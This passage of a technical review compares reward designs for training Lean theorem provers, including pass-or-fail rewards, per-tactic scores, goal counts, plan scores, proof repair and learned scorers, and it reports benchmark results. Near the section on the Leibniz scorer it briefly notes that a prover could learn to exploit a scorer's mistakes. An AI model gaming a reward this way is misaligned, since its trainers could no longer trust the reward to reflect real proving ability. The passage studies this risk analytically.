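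Length is an imperfect measure of a proof's quality. Gu and colleagues complain that trained provers use powerful automatic tactics where a simple step would do, yet a powerful tactic is often the shortest way to write a step. Their method accepts any measure that a program can compute, but it is hard to write a program that measures how well a proof explains a theorem.

The model trained by reinforcement learning also lost variety. With one attempt, it shortened miniF2F proofs by 63.6%, compared with 49.0% for the expert-iteration model. With the best of 32 attempts, the reductions were 70.9% and 72.3%, respectively. So a reward with many possible values doesn't by itself prevent the narrowing that He and colleagues found.

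### How trainers live with the bit

Taking more samples is the simplest remedy, but each one uses computation and most still fail. Trainers can at least avoid updating the model on groups whose samples all pass or all fail, since these provide no information. He et al. collect mixed groups in a buffer and update the model only when the buffer is full.

Training is more efficient with theorems of suitable difficulty, which Ren and colleagues chose for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Seed-Prover's training dropped problems that the model proved more than a quarter of the time, added easier variants of problems that were too hard, and gradually raised the difficulty.

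Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Prover 1.5*, removed training problems that the starting model proved more than three times in a trial run, as well as those it could not prove under any kind of prompt. They kept a problem if the model could prove it only after reading a summary of its own failed attempts, and then trained the model to prove it without the summary. The reward was +1 for a proof that Lean accepted and −1 otherwise. Over more than 1,000 training steps, the pass rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%.

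Filtering keeps training away from theorems on which groups of attempts almost always fail, but it also removes the theorems the model cannot prove at all, which its trainers would most like it to learn.

### Splitting a theorem into subgoals

One way to train on a hard theorem is to break it into easier ones. Suppose a proof has five steps and the model gets each right a quarter of the time, independently. The whole proof then passes about once in a thousand attempts, and a group of 8 attempts contains both passes and failures less than 1% of the time. If each step is a separate theorem, a group of 8 attempts at one step contains both about 90% of the time.

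Ren and colleagues automated the splitting. DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, first thinks through the theorem in ordinary language and then writes an outline in Lean, with `sorry` in place of each missing proof. For the inequality a² + b² ≥ 2ab, an outline could look like this:

```lean
theorem two_ab_le (a b : ℝ) : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 ≥ 2 * a * b := by
  have h₁ : (a - b) ^ 2 ≥ 0 := by sorry
  have h₂ : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 - 2 * a * b ≥ 0 := by sorry
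  linarith
```

A program turns each `have` line into a theorem of its own. It can supply the earlier subgoals as assumptions, so the second one becomes:

```lean
theorem subgoal_2 (a b : ℝ) (h₁ : (a - b) ^ 2 ≥ 0) :
    a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 - 2 * a * b ≥ 0 := by
  sorry
```

A smaller prover with 7 billion parameters then tries to prove the subgoals. If it proves them all, the program puts their proofs back into the outline, which completes the proof of the original theorem.

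Ren and colleagues added the subgoals to the training problems for expert iteration, both with and without the earlier subgoals as assumptions. They also collected several hundred problems that the small prover could solve in pieces but not whole. They paired each problem's complete proof with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning and trained the large prover on these examples before reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek-V3 and the small prover together solved 90.2% of the problems in the validation half of miniF2F, close to the 91.0% that the finished 671-billion-parameter model solved. The finished model was much weaker on university mathematics, where it solved 49 of 658 PutnamBench problems with 1,024 attempts at each.

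Splitting a theorem into subgoals helps only if the subgoals are true and easier to prove than the theorem. Lin and colleagues tried a similar pipeline, in which OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the outlines and an older DeepSeek prover tried to prove the subgoals. The prover alone solved 158 of the 244 miniF2F validation problems. The pipeline solved 76, all but one of which the prover had also solved alone.

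*Seed-Prover 1.5* addresses this by training a separate model to write outlines. Lean checks the structure of each outline, and a language model judges whether its lemmas (intermediate results) are true and make the problem easier. An outline earns +1 if it has at least three lemmas, passes Lean's check and scores at least 0.7 for quality. Every other outline earns −1. The trainers therefore needed a learned judge in addition to Lean, and they reduced the judge's score to pass or fail too.

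### AlphaProof's practice problems

AlphaProof's search uses a 3-billion-parameter network to propose tactics and predict how many proof steps remain. The network learned first from general code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Mathlib proofs, and finally from its own attempts at the 80 million translated problems.

AlphaProof treats failures differently from GRPO. According to Hubert and colleagues, it discards failed attempts and learns only from completed proofs and disproofs, so a near miss has no effect on the network. AlphaProof does estimate partial progress by predicting how many steps remain, but it learns to make that prediction from finished proofs, and the prediction can be wrong.

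AlphaProof uses a program called the matchmaker to choose its next problem. The matchmaker gives priority to problems that AlphaProof has rarely or never tried, or has solved in some but not all recent attempts. It also allows more search after repeated failures, up to a limit. Giving priority to problems with mixed results keeps AlphaProof in the same range of difficulty where GRPO gets groups with both passes and failures.

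For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues to train after it receives the statement it has to prove (the target). A Gemini language model writes variants of the target, such as special cases, generalizations and possible lemmas, then writes more variants based on the promising ones. Up to 15 rounds of this produce hundreds of thousands of variants. AlphaProof then runs its usual training loop on the variants and the target together. Even if it cannot prove the target at first, it can prove some of the variants and learn from those.

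| Computation per problem | Past IMO problems | PutnamBench test problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes, search only | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours, search only | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days, with variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days, with variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

A TPU is a Google chip for running neural networks. The IMO set leaves out geometry. The setting in the last row uses 1,000 times as much computation as the one in the second row and solves about 15 more problems per hundred.

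### Medals and their cost

The best argument for simple rewards is their record. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof and its partner system for geometry scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem, which only five human contestants solved.

AlphaProof's reward isn't strictly binary, so Seed-Prover is a cleaner test of pass-or-fail rewards. Its reward was 1 or 0, apart from a penalty for not stating lemmas first. Together with a separate geometry program, it proved five of the six 2025 IMO problems. *Aristotle* (Achim, Best and colleagues, 2025) reports gold-medal-level performance on the same problems with a system that combines informal reasoning and Lean.

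*Seed-Prover 1.5* solved 580 of 660 PutnamBench problems, or 88%, and 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition within nine hours. To produce these results, the training signal must have been strong enough to learn from.

AlphaProof and Seed-Prover needed a great deal of computation. Translating AlphaProof's training problems used about 100,000 TPU days and the main training about 80,000, or almost 500 years on one chip in total. Each of its three IMO solutions took another two to three days of training on variants of the problem. Hubert and colleagues think that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups. Seed-Prover worked for days on its hardest problems, generating about 5,000 conjectures and trying to prove or disprove each one.

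Later systems needed less compute. Seed-Prover 1.5 averaged 10 days on one Nvidia H20 chip per PutnamBench problem, compared with AlphaProof's 500 TPU days, though the chips and the exact problem sets differ. Training the prover was only part of the reason. The trained prover alone, with a smaller compute budget, solved 359 of the 660 problems. The full system added a model that writes proofs in ordinary language, the model that writes outlines, and a search over their lemmas.

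The medals show that a reward without partial credit can produce a strong prover, given enough suitable problems and computation. A finer reward might have done the same with fewer problems or less computation. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model on each kind of reward, with the same amount of computation.

Proving theorems has since become much cheaper with systems that make heavy use of Lean's messages. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models a simple loop for editing a Lean file and seeing the errors and open goals after every change. With one run per problem, GPT-5.5 solved 670 of the 672 problems now in PutnamBench, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six from the 2026 IMO. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model with downloadable weights, solved 598 PutnamBench problems at an estimated $1.08 each. GPT-5.2 solved the one 2025 Putnam problem that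 Seed-Prover 1.5 had failed to solve, at a cost of $81.52. The loop involves no training, so these results are little evidence of which reward is best, but they show how much a model can do with the information that a binary reward leaves out.

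## Finer rewards for Lean proofs that fail

Trainers can base partial credit for a failed proof on Lean's reports of which tactics ran without an error, or on a learned scorer, which is a model trained or prompted to judge how good a proof attempt is. Rewards based on Lean's reports have so far brought small gains. Learned scorers still make many mistakes on Lean proofs, and it is not yet known whether they would help in training.

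### A score for every tactic

In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun keep the usual reward of 1 or 0 for the whole proof and add a score for each tactic. A program collects the tactics from Lean's syntax tree and sorts them by starting position, which is the order the model wrote them in.

The program then finds the first tactic with an error. Later tactics may still run without complaint, but Kim and Yun count everything from the first error on as wrong. A language model writes from left to right, they argue, so it wrote the later tactics as the continuation of a proof that was already broken. The k-th tactic, T_k, gets the score

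$$\varphi(T_k) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the whole proof passes} \\ -0.05 & \text{if it fails and } T_k \text{ comes before the first error} \\ -0.1 & \text{if it fails and } T_k \text{ has the first error or comes later.} \end{cases}$$

The program turns the score into an advantage by subtracting the share of the group's proofs that passed. It adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage only at the first token of the tactic. That token belongs to the tactic's keyword, such as `have` or `linarith`, which determines what kind of step follows.

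The middle column shows the advantages the formulas give when one proof in a group of four passes, with the standard deviation computed by dividing by 4. The last column is for a group in which all four fail.

| Token | One of four passes | All four fail |
|---|---|---|
| First token of a tactic in the passing proof | +2.48 | – |
| Other tokens in the passing proof | +1.73 | – |
| First token of a tactic before the first error | −0.88 | −0.05 |
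| First token of a tactic from the first error on | −0.93 | −0.10 |
| Other tokens in a failed proof | −0.58 | 0 |

The last column shows the main advantage, since ordinary GRPO provides no training signal when every proof in a group fails. But the partial credit is only a slightly smaller penalty. In the mixed group, the first token of a sound tactic gets −0.88, which is close to the −0.93 for a tactic after the error and worse than the −0.58 it would get from ordinary GRPO.

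The three failed attempts at a² + b² ≥ 2ab show how the scores relate to the seriousness of a mistake. Suppose an error counts against the innermost tactic that contains it.

| Attempt | Tactics that score −0.05 | Tactics that score −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A (sign error) | `have h`, `have e` | `ring`, `rw`, `exact`, `linarith` |
| B (assumes a = b) | `have h` | `linarith`, `rw`, `linarith` |
| C (wrong library name) | none | `have h`, `have e`, `ring`, `linarith` |

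Attempt C has the right mathematics but gets the worst scores, because its wrong name is in the first tactic. In attempt B, the `have` that introduces the false claim a = b counts as sound, because the error is in the `linarith` that tries to prove it. If an error also counted against the `have` around it, every tactic in all three attempts would score −0.1, and the scores would not distinguish the attempts.

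### Small gains, and where they come from

Kim and Yun trained two provers with 7 billion parameters each, on 10,000 problems. The runs took less than a day on four graphics processors. They tested the provers on miniF2F and on ProofNet, a set of problems from undergraduate textbooks. These are the results for one of the provers, STP-Lean, as the percentage of problems solved with 32 or 64 attempts:

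| Training | miniF2F, 32 | miniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| Whole-proof reward only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Whole-proof reward and tactic scores | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| … without the first-error rule | 56.4 | 58.2 | 17.4 | 18.3 |
| … without subtracting the group's pass rate | 56.7 | 57.4 | 17.9 | 18.3 |
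| … with the score on every token of a tactic | 56.3 | 57.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| … with the score on the last token | 56.7 | 57.5 | 17.2 | 17.7 |
| … with −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof | 57.7 | 58.7 | 17.6 | 18.1 |

With 64 attempts, the full method scores 2.5 percentage points higher on miniF2F than the starting model and 1.3 points higher than training with the whole-proof reward alone. The 1.3-point difference is about three of the 244 test problems, and the standard deviations are about half a point. On ProofNet, the method helps with 32 attempts but not with 64.

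The gains were similar or smaller for the other prover, a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. Its score on miniF2F with 64 attempts rose from 57.2% to 57.4% with the whole-proof reward and to 57.8% with both rewards. The tactic scores alone also gave 57.8% for this prover, but only 56.8% for STP-Lean, hardly better than no training.

In the version in the last row of the table, every tactic in a failed proof gets −0.1, regardless of where the error is. This version still beat the whole-proof reward by 0.8 points on miniF2F with 64 attempts, and with 32 attempts it beat the full method. Much of the gain on miniF2F may therefore come from the extra weight on first tokens, or from learning from groups in which every attempt fails. On ProofNet, the full method did about one point better than this version, or roughly two of the 186 test problems.

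The time limit for Lean also affected the results. Kim and Yun tried limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds for each proof. The 5-second limit did worst because even fairly simple proofs often took longer, so too few attempts passed. They chose 15 seconds as the best balance. Limits of 10 and 15 seconds sometimes beat 30, and they think this is because a short limit steers the model towards short, standard proofs, which may generalize better.

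A proof that times out gets 0 for the outcome and 0 for its tactics. A sound tactic in a failed proof gets −0.05, so a proof that is too slow to check scores slightly better than one that Lean rejects.

### Sound steps that lead nowhere

Kim and Yun describe a failed proof in which the error is less of a problem than the steps before it. The first problem of the 2019 IMO concerns functions f from whole numbers to whole numbers that satisfy

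$$f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a+b)) \quad \text{for all } a \text{ and } b.$$

The task is to show that f is either zero everywhere or of the form f(z) = 2z + c. After training, the model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results and called `omega`. The remaining goal concerned an unknown function and all whole numbers z, which is beyond the linear arithmetic that `omega` can handle.

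Lean correctly accepted all nine substitutions because each one follows from the assumption, so they got the milder score of −0.05. The approach was already unproductive before the first error, but the scores cannot reflect this.

A better score would measure how much a step improves the chance of finishing the proof. If V(s) is the probability that the model completes a partial proof s, the ideal score for a step from s to s′ is V(s′) − V(s). Adding bonuses of this form doesn't change which strategy is best, a long-standing result in reinforcement learning, because the bonuses sum to the difference between V at the end and V at the start.

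Kim and Yun treat their scores as a crude version of this difference, but they do not claim to have proved that the theory carries over. In their model, a proof succeeds if none of the remaining steps has an error, so every accepted step makes success more likely. The nine substitutions are a counterexample, since Lean accepted them all but the proof was no closer to completion. Lean does not estimate V(s), so training would need a learned estimate, similar to AlphaProof's prediction of how many steps remain.

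### Counting goals and tactics

Lean also reports how many goals are open before and after each tactic. Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025), in *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, used this count to train a model that proposes one tactic at a time. An invalid tactic earns 0. A valid one earns

$$2 \ln\left(1 + e^{x/2}\right),$$

where x is the number of goals before the tactic minus the number after it. Closing one goal earns about 1.95 and leaving the number unchanged earns 1.39. Splitting one goal into two earns only 0.95, although a proof by induction has to begin that way.

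The training improved the model's tactics much more than the share of theorems it proved. Lean accepted an average of 51.0% of every eight tactics the model proposed, up from 40.8%. The share of theorems proved rose from 52.76% to 53.21%, though the model found proofs in up to 20% less time.

Rajaee and colleagues also trained models simply to prefer valid tactics to invalid ones, using a different method that learns from pairs of tactics. In the best runs, the models proposed more valid tactics than the starting model but proved slightly fewer of the theorems (50.25% to 50.90%). The two experiments used different training methods as well as different rewards, so the goal count may not explain the whole difference in results. But they show that a model can get better at writing tactics Lean accepts without getting better at proving theorems.

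Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, found no clear benefit from finer rewards either. They worked at the Chinese company Kuaishou with a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover. Besides a plain reward for success or failure, they tried adding one of three bonuses:

- The number of tactics in the proof. The idea was to favour proofs with fewer tactics, although the formula as printed adds the count and so favours longer ones.
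- The average power of the tactics, taken from a fixed list in which a tactic such as `ring` counts as powerful because it can replace many manual steps.
- The share of open goals that each tactic closes. A tactic that creates new goals gets 0, the same as one that achieves nothing.

| Reward | miniF2F, 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.1% |
| Success or failure only | 68.4% |
| With the tactic count | 69.2% |
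| With tactic power | 68.0% |
| With closed goals | 67.2% |

Training with the tactic-count bonus led to about two more solved problems than training with the plain reward, while the tactic-power bonus led to one fewer and the closed-goals bonus to three fewer. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The bonuses also applied only to proofs that passed, so attempts A, B and C would still have received the same reward. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about partial credit for failed proofs, though it shows that plausible measures of quality can fail to help.

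### Scoring the plan for a proof

Partial credit is easier to define for a plan that splits a theorem into lemmas, because Lean can check the plan before anyone has proved the lemmas. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) built a reward on this idea for proofs that computer programs meet their specifications.

One of their examples is a program that must return the number that appears once in a list where every other number appears twice. The plan splits the theorem about this program into two lemmas. The first is that filtering the list for that number returns a single element, and the second is that every other number appears twice.

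The score for a plan has two parts. The first is v, which is 1 if Lean accepts a proof of the theorem from the lemmas and random tests find no counterexample to any lemma. Otherwise v is 0. The tests are necessary because a false lemma can make the rest of the plan trivial. The second part, r, measures how much simpler the lemmas are than the theorem:

$$S = v \cdot r, \qquad r = \max\left(1 - \frac{\bar{d}}{d(G)},\ 0\right), \qquad \bar{d} = T \log \sum_i e^{d(L_i)/T}.$$

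G is the theorem, the L_i are the lemmas, and d is the number of operators in a statement, such as "and", "for all", + and the program's own functions. d̄ is close to the count for the most complicated lemma, and the constant T determines how much the other lemmas affect it. In the example, the theorem has 18 operators and the lemmas have 7 and 8. With T = 1, d̄ is about 8.3 and the plan scores 0.54.

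This gives a plan a score anywhere between 0 and 1, but a failed proof of a lemma still earns no reward. According to Li, Yang and colleagues, when trainers simply combine the two rewards, the plan score dominates and the model stops getting better at writing proofs. They therefore used reinforcement learning only for plans and trained the model to write proofs by imitating successful ones.

The 8-billion-parameter model from Li, Yang and colleagues proved 62.0% of 427 programs correct, 2.6 times as many as the best competitor. It searched for plans and repaired its proofs, while the competitors wrote up to 128 complete proofs for each program, so the comparison doesn't control for computation. The plan score helped choose plans during both this search and training. Li, Yang and colleagues describe the improvement from reinforcement learning as modest, so most of the advantage probably came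 from other parts of the system.

Operator counts are a rough guide to difficulty. Fermat's Last Theorem has a very short statement, so a plan that reduced a long but routine theorem to it would get a high score. Random testing would not catch the problem, because Fermat's Last Theorem is true. The language-model judge in *Seed-Prover 1.5* doesn't rely on operator counts, but it can be wrong.

### Reading the messages instead of scoring them

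A model can also read Lean's messages and use them to repair its proof. Training can still give the final version a reward of 1 or 0, without converting the messages into a score.

This handles the three attempts better than the tactic scores do. The messages point to the small repairs that attempts A and C need to earn 1, while no small repair would fix attempt B. Success after a small change is good evidence that the first version was close, but a strong model may also succeed by discarding a hopeless attempt and writing a new proof.

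Ji, Liu and colleagues trained their models to repair proofs in this way. They first collected about 7,000 examples for the models to imitate, some of which paired a failed proof with a correction by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For reinforcement learning, they used theorems that the model had proved in one to four of eight trial attempts. The algorithm ignored the tokens in Lean's messages, since the model had not written them.

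| Training | Kimina-Prover, 7B | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.1% | 75.6% |
| Reinforcement learning without messages | 65.5% | 75.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with messages | 68.4% | 76.6% |

These are scores on miniF2F with 32 attempts. Before any repair, the trained Kimina model solved 64.7%, so one round of repair added 3.7 points, or about nine problems. None of the three finer rewards added nearly as much. Two further rounds of repair added only 0.8 points. The stronger DeepSeek model gained less, which Ji, Liu and colleagues attribute partly to a shortage of problems it solved only some of the time.

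Most Lean datasets contain only correct proofs, which makes it harder to teach models to repair failed ones. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, therefore built a dataset of 260,000 failed proofs, each with Lean's messages, a corrected proof and a plain-language explanation of the mistake. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on this data repaired proofs in one try more often than the strongest open-source model they compared it with.

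As in *h1*, models can also use the messages without special training. *LEAP* (2026) puts Google's general-purpose model Gemini-3.1-pro into an agentic framework, a program in which the model works in many steps with tools such as Lean. The success rate rose from under 10% to 70% on Lean-IMO-Bench, a benchmark of olympiad problems introduced in the same paper. The system received only the Lean statements, without written proofs to follow. The increase is far larger than any gain from finer rewards, but it came from the whole framework and much more computation, without any training.

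Tan (2026), in the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, separates some of these effects. Tan's system for proving programs correct in Lean solved 46.2% of a small pilot set when it only repaired proofs directly. With the same model, it solved 69.2% when it split the task into subgoals and used a component that revises proofs. Another component judged whether an approach was making progress, so that the system could abandon approaches that weren't working. Results remained weak on a harder benchmark taken from real cryptographic software, and Tan names better evaluation of progress as one of the things still missing. Even with repair, someone or something has to judge an unfinished proof to decide when to stop repairing it.

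### Learned scorers

A learned scorer might detect a good idea in attempt A and none in attempt B. The simplest kind predicts Lean's output. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) describes three such models, with 395 million to 8 billion parameters. Two predict only whether a proof is valid, and the third copies the proof and inserts the predicted Lean messages.

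Such a model could save computing time, but if it predicted the verdict perfectly, attempts A, B and C would all still get 0. It could also report the probability that a proof passes, say 40% for one proof and 1% for another. That probability would measure the model's uncertainty about the verdict, so it should be close to zero for an otherwise perfect proof with an obvious typing error.

Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, tested how well existing language models judge Lean proofs. Their benchmark has 250 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect proof of the same theorem from miniF2F. There are 50 pairs for each of five kinds of error:

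- A minimal change, such as swapping two hypotheses. If h1 says a < b and h2 says b < c, then `lt_trans h1 h2` proves a < c and `lt_trans h2 h1` fails.
- An incorrect proof with added comments that explain the faulty reasoning as if it were right.
- Python code in place of a Lean proof.
- A typical mistake of language models, such as using the wrong library theorem.
- A long and sophisticated-looking proof that fails.

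Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the errors and the misleading comments. Checking the incorrect proofs in Lean confirmed that they fail, except for the Python code, which isn't written in Lean.

In the pointwise test, one of the benchmark's two kinds of test, the model scores each proof separately and has to give the correct one a higher score. Ties count as wrong, so random whole-number scores from 1 to 5 would succeed 40% of the time, compared with 50% if ties never occurred.

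In the pairwise test, the model sees both proofs and chooses one, then chooses again with the order reversed. It succeeds only if it is right both times. A model that guesses at random succeeds on 25% of pairs, and one that always picks the first proof succeeds on none. The table lists the model with the best pairwise result from each family, and all results are percentages.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Selene-1-70B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B |
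|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Frontier model | Trained as a judge | General open model | Theorem prover |
| Pointwise, all pairs | 70.1 | 46.8 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| Pairwise, all pairs | 59.8 | 44.4 | 37.6 | 24.4 |
| Minimal change | 46 | 44 | 32 | 8 |
| Misleading comments | 52 | 44 | 44 | 28 |
| Python code | 72 | 96 | 94 | 46 |
| Typical mistake | 50 | 18 | 14 | 18 |
| Long incorrect proof | 60 | 20 | 4 | 22 |

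The rows for single kinds of error are pairwise results. Selene's overall score depends heavily on recognising Python. On the other four kinds of error it averages 31.5%, not far above the 25% that coin flips would give. Claude Opus 4.5 did best overall, though it may have had an advantage in spotting errors it had written itself.

The theorem provers did worst, even though they are trained on Lean proofs. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that provers learn to write correct proofs but get little practice in finding mistakes. Some provers also strongly favored one position. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B chose the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% of the time when it came second, so it picked the first proof almost regardless of content.

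Ulusan and colleagues conclude that most models perform no better than guessing. That is true if guessing means a score of 50%. Only four of the 26 models exceed 50% in the pointwise test, and only Claude Opus 4.5 does in the pairwise test. But independent coin flips would score 25% in the pairwise test, and 17 of the 26 models do better than that, several only slightly. Current models may well score higher, because newer versions have replaced all of the frontier models in the study and most of the provers have only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

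A high score would still not show that a model can give useful partial credit. Every pair contains one correct proof, which Lean can already identify. To replace the zeros in training, a scorer has to rank two proofs that both fail, such as A and B, and the benchmark has no such pairs.

*Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (Ji, Tan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what partial credit requires. Its scorer, Leibniz, takes the goals and assumptions at some point in a Lean proof and a proposed next step in ordinary language. It writes a short critique and gives the step separate scores from 1 to 5 for its logic, its fit with the current goal, and its clarity.

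The separate scores can distinguish a bad idea from a good one that doesn't fit the proof. In one example, the goal is to show that n × n is positive when n is positive, and the proposed step invokes the Pythagorean theorem. Leibniz is supposed to give this step a moderate score for logic and a low one for fit.

Whole-number scores are coarse, since steps that deserve 3.6 and 4.4 would both get a 4. Leibniz therefore still writes a whole number, but the training program reads the probabilities that the model gave to each of the five possible scores and computes their average:

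$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{5} i \cdot P(i).$$

If the model gives a probability of 0.4 to a 3 and 0.6 to a 4, the score is the weighted average, 3.6. Training pushes this average towards human experts' scores, which can include fractions.

Leibniz has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 1,800 examples. On a test set of 400, Ji, Tan and colleagues measured how often it scored a correct proposal higher than a flawed one for the same goal, which random guessing would do half the time.

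| Scorer | Correct ranking |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, before training | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o, without special training | 72.4% |
| Same small model, whole-number scores | 78.5% |
| Same small model, separate numerical output | 81.2% |
| Leibniz | 84.6% |

The model with a separate numerical output came slightly closer to the experts' actual scores than Leibniz did, but it gives no explanation. GPT-4o, the only large model in the comparison, dates from 2024, so the table doesn't show how a small specialised scorer compares with current general models.

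A scorer that ranks more than 80% of a fixed test set correctly may not be accurate enough for training, because the prover would produce new proposals and could learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Ji, Tan and colleagues recommend using Leibniz to rank or filter steps before Lean checks the proof, and leave its use in reinforcement learning to future work.

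## Why Lean cannot check a proof written in ordinary language

Before Lean can check a written proof, a translator, now usually a language model, has to turn it into Lean code. The translation must spell out many things that the written proof leaves to the reader. If Lean rejects the translation, the original argument may still be right.

### What one sentence leaves out

The average of two numbers is never more than the larger of the two. A short written proof goes: "We may assume that a ≥ b. Then the larger number is a, and (a + b)/2 ≤ (a + a)/2 = a." In Lean, it could look like this:

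```lean
theorem average_le_max (a b : ℝ) : (a + b) / 2 ≤ max a b := by
  wlog h : b ≤ a with H
  · rw [add_comm a b, max_comm a b]
    exact H b a (not_le.mp h).le
  · rw [max_eq_left h]
    linarith
```

The tactic `wlog`, short for "without loss of generality", corresponds to "we may assume that a ≥ b". It creates two goals. The last two lines prove the goal in which a ≥ b, much as the written proof does. The two lines before them deal with the case a < b, which the written proof skips. The translator had to add:

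- The types of a and b. The written proof just calls them numbers. If they were natural numbers, Lean's division would round down, and (1 + 2)/2 would be 1. Liehr and colleagues give the example of the function f(x) = x², which can take real numbers to real numbers or natural numbers to natural numbers. A reader works out which from the context, but Lean code has to specify it.
- A name for the assumption that a ≥ b. Here it is h, and the library result `max_eq_left` uses it to show that the larger number is a.
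- A proof of the symmetry. Swapping a and b changes neither the average nor the maximum, so the case a < b follows from the other case. H is the theorem for all pairs in the right order, and the proof applies it to b and a.
- The names of the library results, such as `max_comm` for the fact that the order of the two numbers doesn't affect their maximum.

When a proof says "we may assume that a ≥ b" because the problem is symmetric in a and b, the symmetry needs a proof, since the step is not always valid. If it always were, it would show that a − b ≥ 0 for all real a and b, which is false. The writer may instead mean that the case a < b is trivial or was dealt with earlier, and each of these meanings requires different Lean code.

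Written mathematics also omits conditions. *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes an exam problem that asks for a proof that a closed convex set C in a certain kind of space has a point at minimum distance from any given point. The problem doesn't say that C is nonempty, because no examiner would expect a student to worry about the empty set. The claim is false for the empty set, so the Lean version adds the hypothesis that C is nonempty.

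### Three reasons for a failed translation

When a translated proof fails, there are three possible causes:

- The argument is wrong.
- The translation is wrong. According to *FaithSieve* (2026), a translator may omit an assumption, reverse an implication, change "for all" to "there exists", or make the conclusion stronger or weaker.
- The argument and the translation are right, but the formal prover could not fill in the details. It may not know that `max_eq_left` exists, or it may run out of time on a step that the author called obvious.

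The reward is 0 in each case. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which covers systems that use Lean to check final answers, similarly separates whether an answer is correct, whether Lean code represents it well, and whether the prover can settle it within its budget.

Failures in translation or formal proving can cause many correct proofs to be rejected. As an invented example, suppose a model writes 100 proofs and 60 are correct. If translation and formal proving both succeed for 40% of the correct proofs, and no wrong proof passes, then 24 proofs pass and 76 fail. Of the 76 that fail, 36 are correct, or about 47%.

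In general, if a share p of the written proofs is right and a share s of those survives translation, the share of right proofs among the rejected ones is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}.$$

| Share of right proofs that survive | 30% of proofs right | 60% right | 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 57% | 89% |
| 40% | 20% | 47% | 84% |
| 80% | 8% | 23% | 64% |
| 95% | 2% | 7% | 31% |

As a model gets better at mathematics, a larger share of its zero rewards are false rejections, unless the translation improves too. When a model is right 90% of the time, almost a third of the rejections are mistaken even if the translator preserves 95% of correct proofs.

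A reward like this would still favour correct proofs on average, since some of them pass and wrong ones never do. But training would have fewer successes to learn from. If 5% of a model's written proofs are correct, a group of eight attempts contains a correct proof about 34% of the time. If 40% of the correct proofs still pass after translation into Lean, the group contains a passing proof about 15% of the time.

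Some correct proofs are easier to translate into Lean than others. An algebraic argument may translate almost line by line, while one that refers to a picture may not translate at all. Training would then favour algebraic proofs, even where the proof that uses a picture is better.

Translating each proof several times would let Lean accept more of the correct ones. If each try succeeded 40% of the time, independently of the others, four tries would produce at least one successful translation for 87% of correct proofs. But real failures are not independent, because an obscure step is likely to cause trouble in every try. Extra tries also give the translator more chances to turn an incorrect proof into a correct one.

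### Right proofs that fail in Lean

Pu and colleagues measured the difference between written and formal proofs on 200 problems in mathematical analysis. Half are at undergraduate level and half come from exams for doctoral students. In the written test, a model had one attempt at each problem and GPT-5.5 graded the result. In the Lean test, it had 32 attempts. These are the numbers of problems with a correct proof, out of 100 at each level:

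| Model | Undergraduate, written | Undergraduate, Lean | Doctoral, written | Doctoral, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90 | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 7 | 66 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66 | 1 | 42 | 0 |

GLM-5.1 failed in Lean on 99 of the undergraduate problems, but GPT-5.5 graded its ordinary-language proofs as correct for at least 89 of them. GPT-5.5 may have accepted some incorrect proofs, but it would have to be wrong about nearly every proof to explain a gap this large.

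Human experts wrote the Lean statements, and three others translated each one back into ordinary mathematics to check it, so badly translated theorems can't explain the result either. The models only had to supply the proof. However, they could not run Lean to see their errors, and earlier sections showed how much that feedback can help.

Skill in Lean seems partly separate from skill in mathematics. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote fewer correct proofs in ordinary language than GLM-5.1 but did better in Lean. So did Nemotron-3-Nano, a much smaller model whose training included many Lean proofs, which solved four of the undergraduate problems in Lean.

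Many errors came from distinctions that written proofs leave implicit. For example, the type Lean uses for the measure (roughly, the size) of a set includes infinity, and models often confused it with the ordinary real numbers. Pu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck for models like GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-235B is expressing their reasoning as valid Lean code. This matches what Jiang and colleagues found in algebra.

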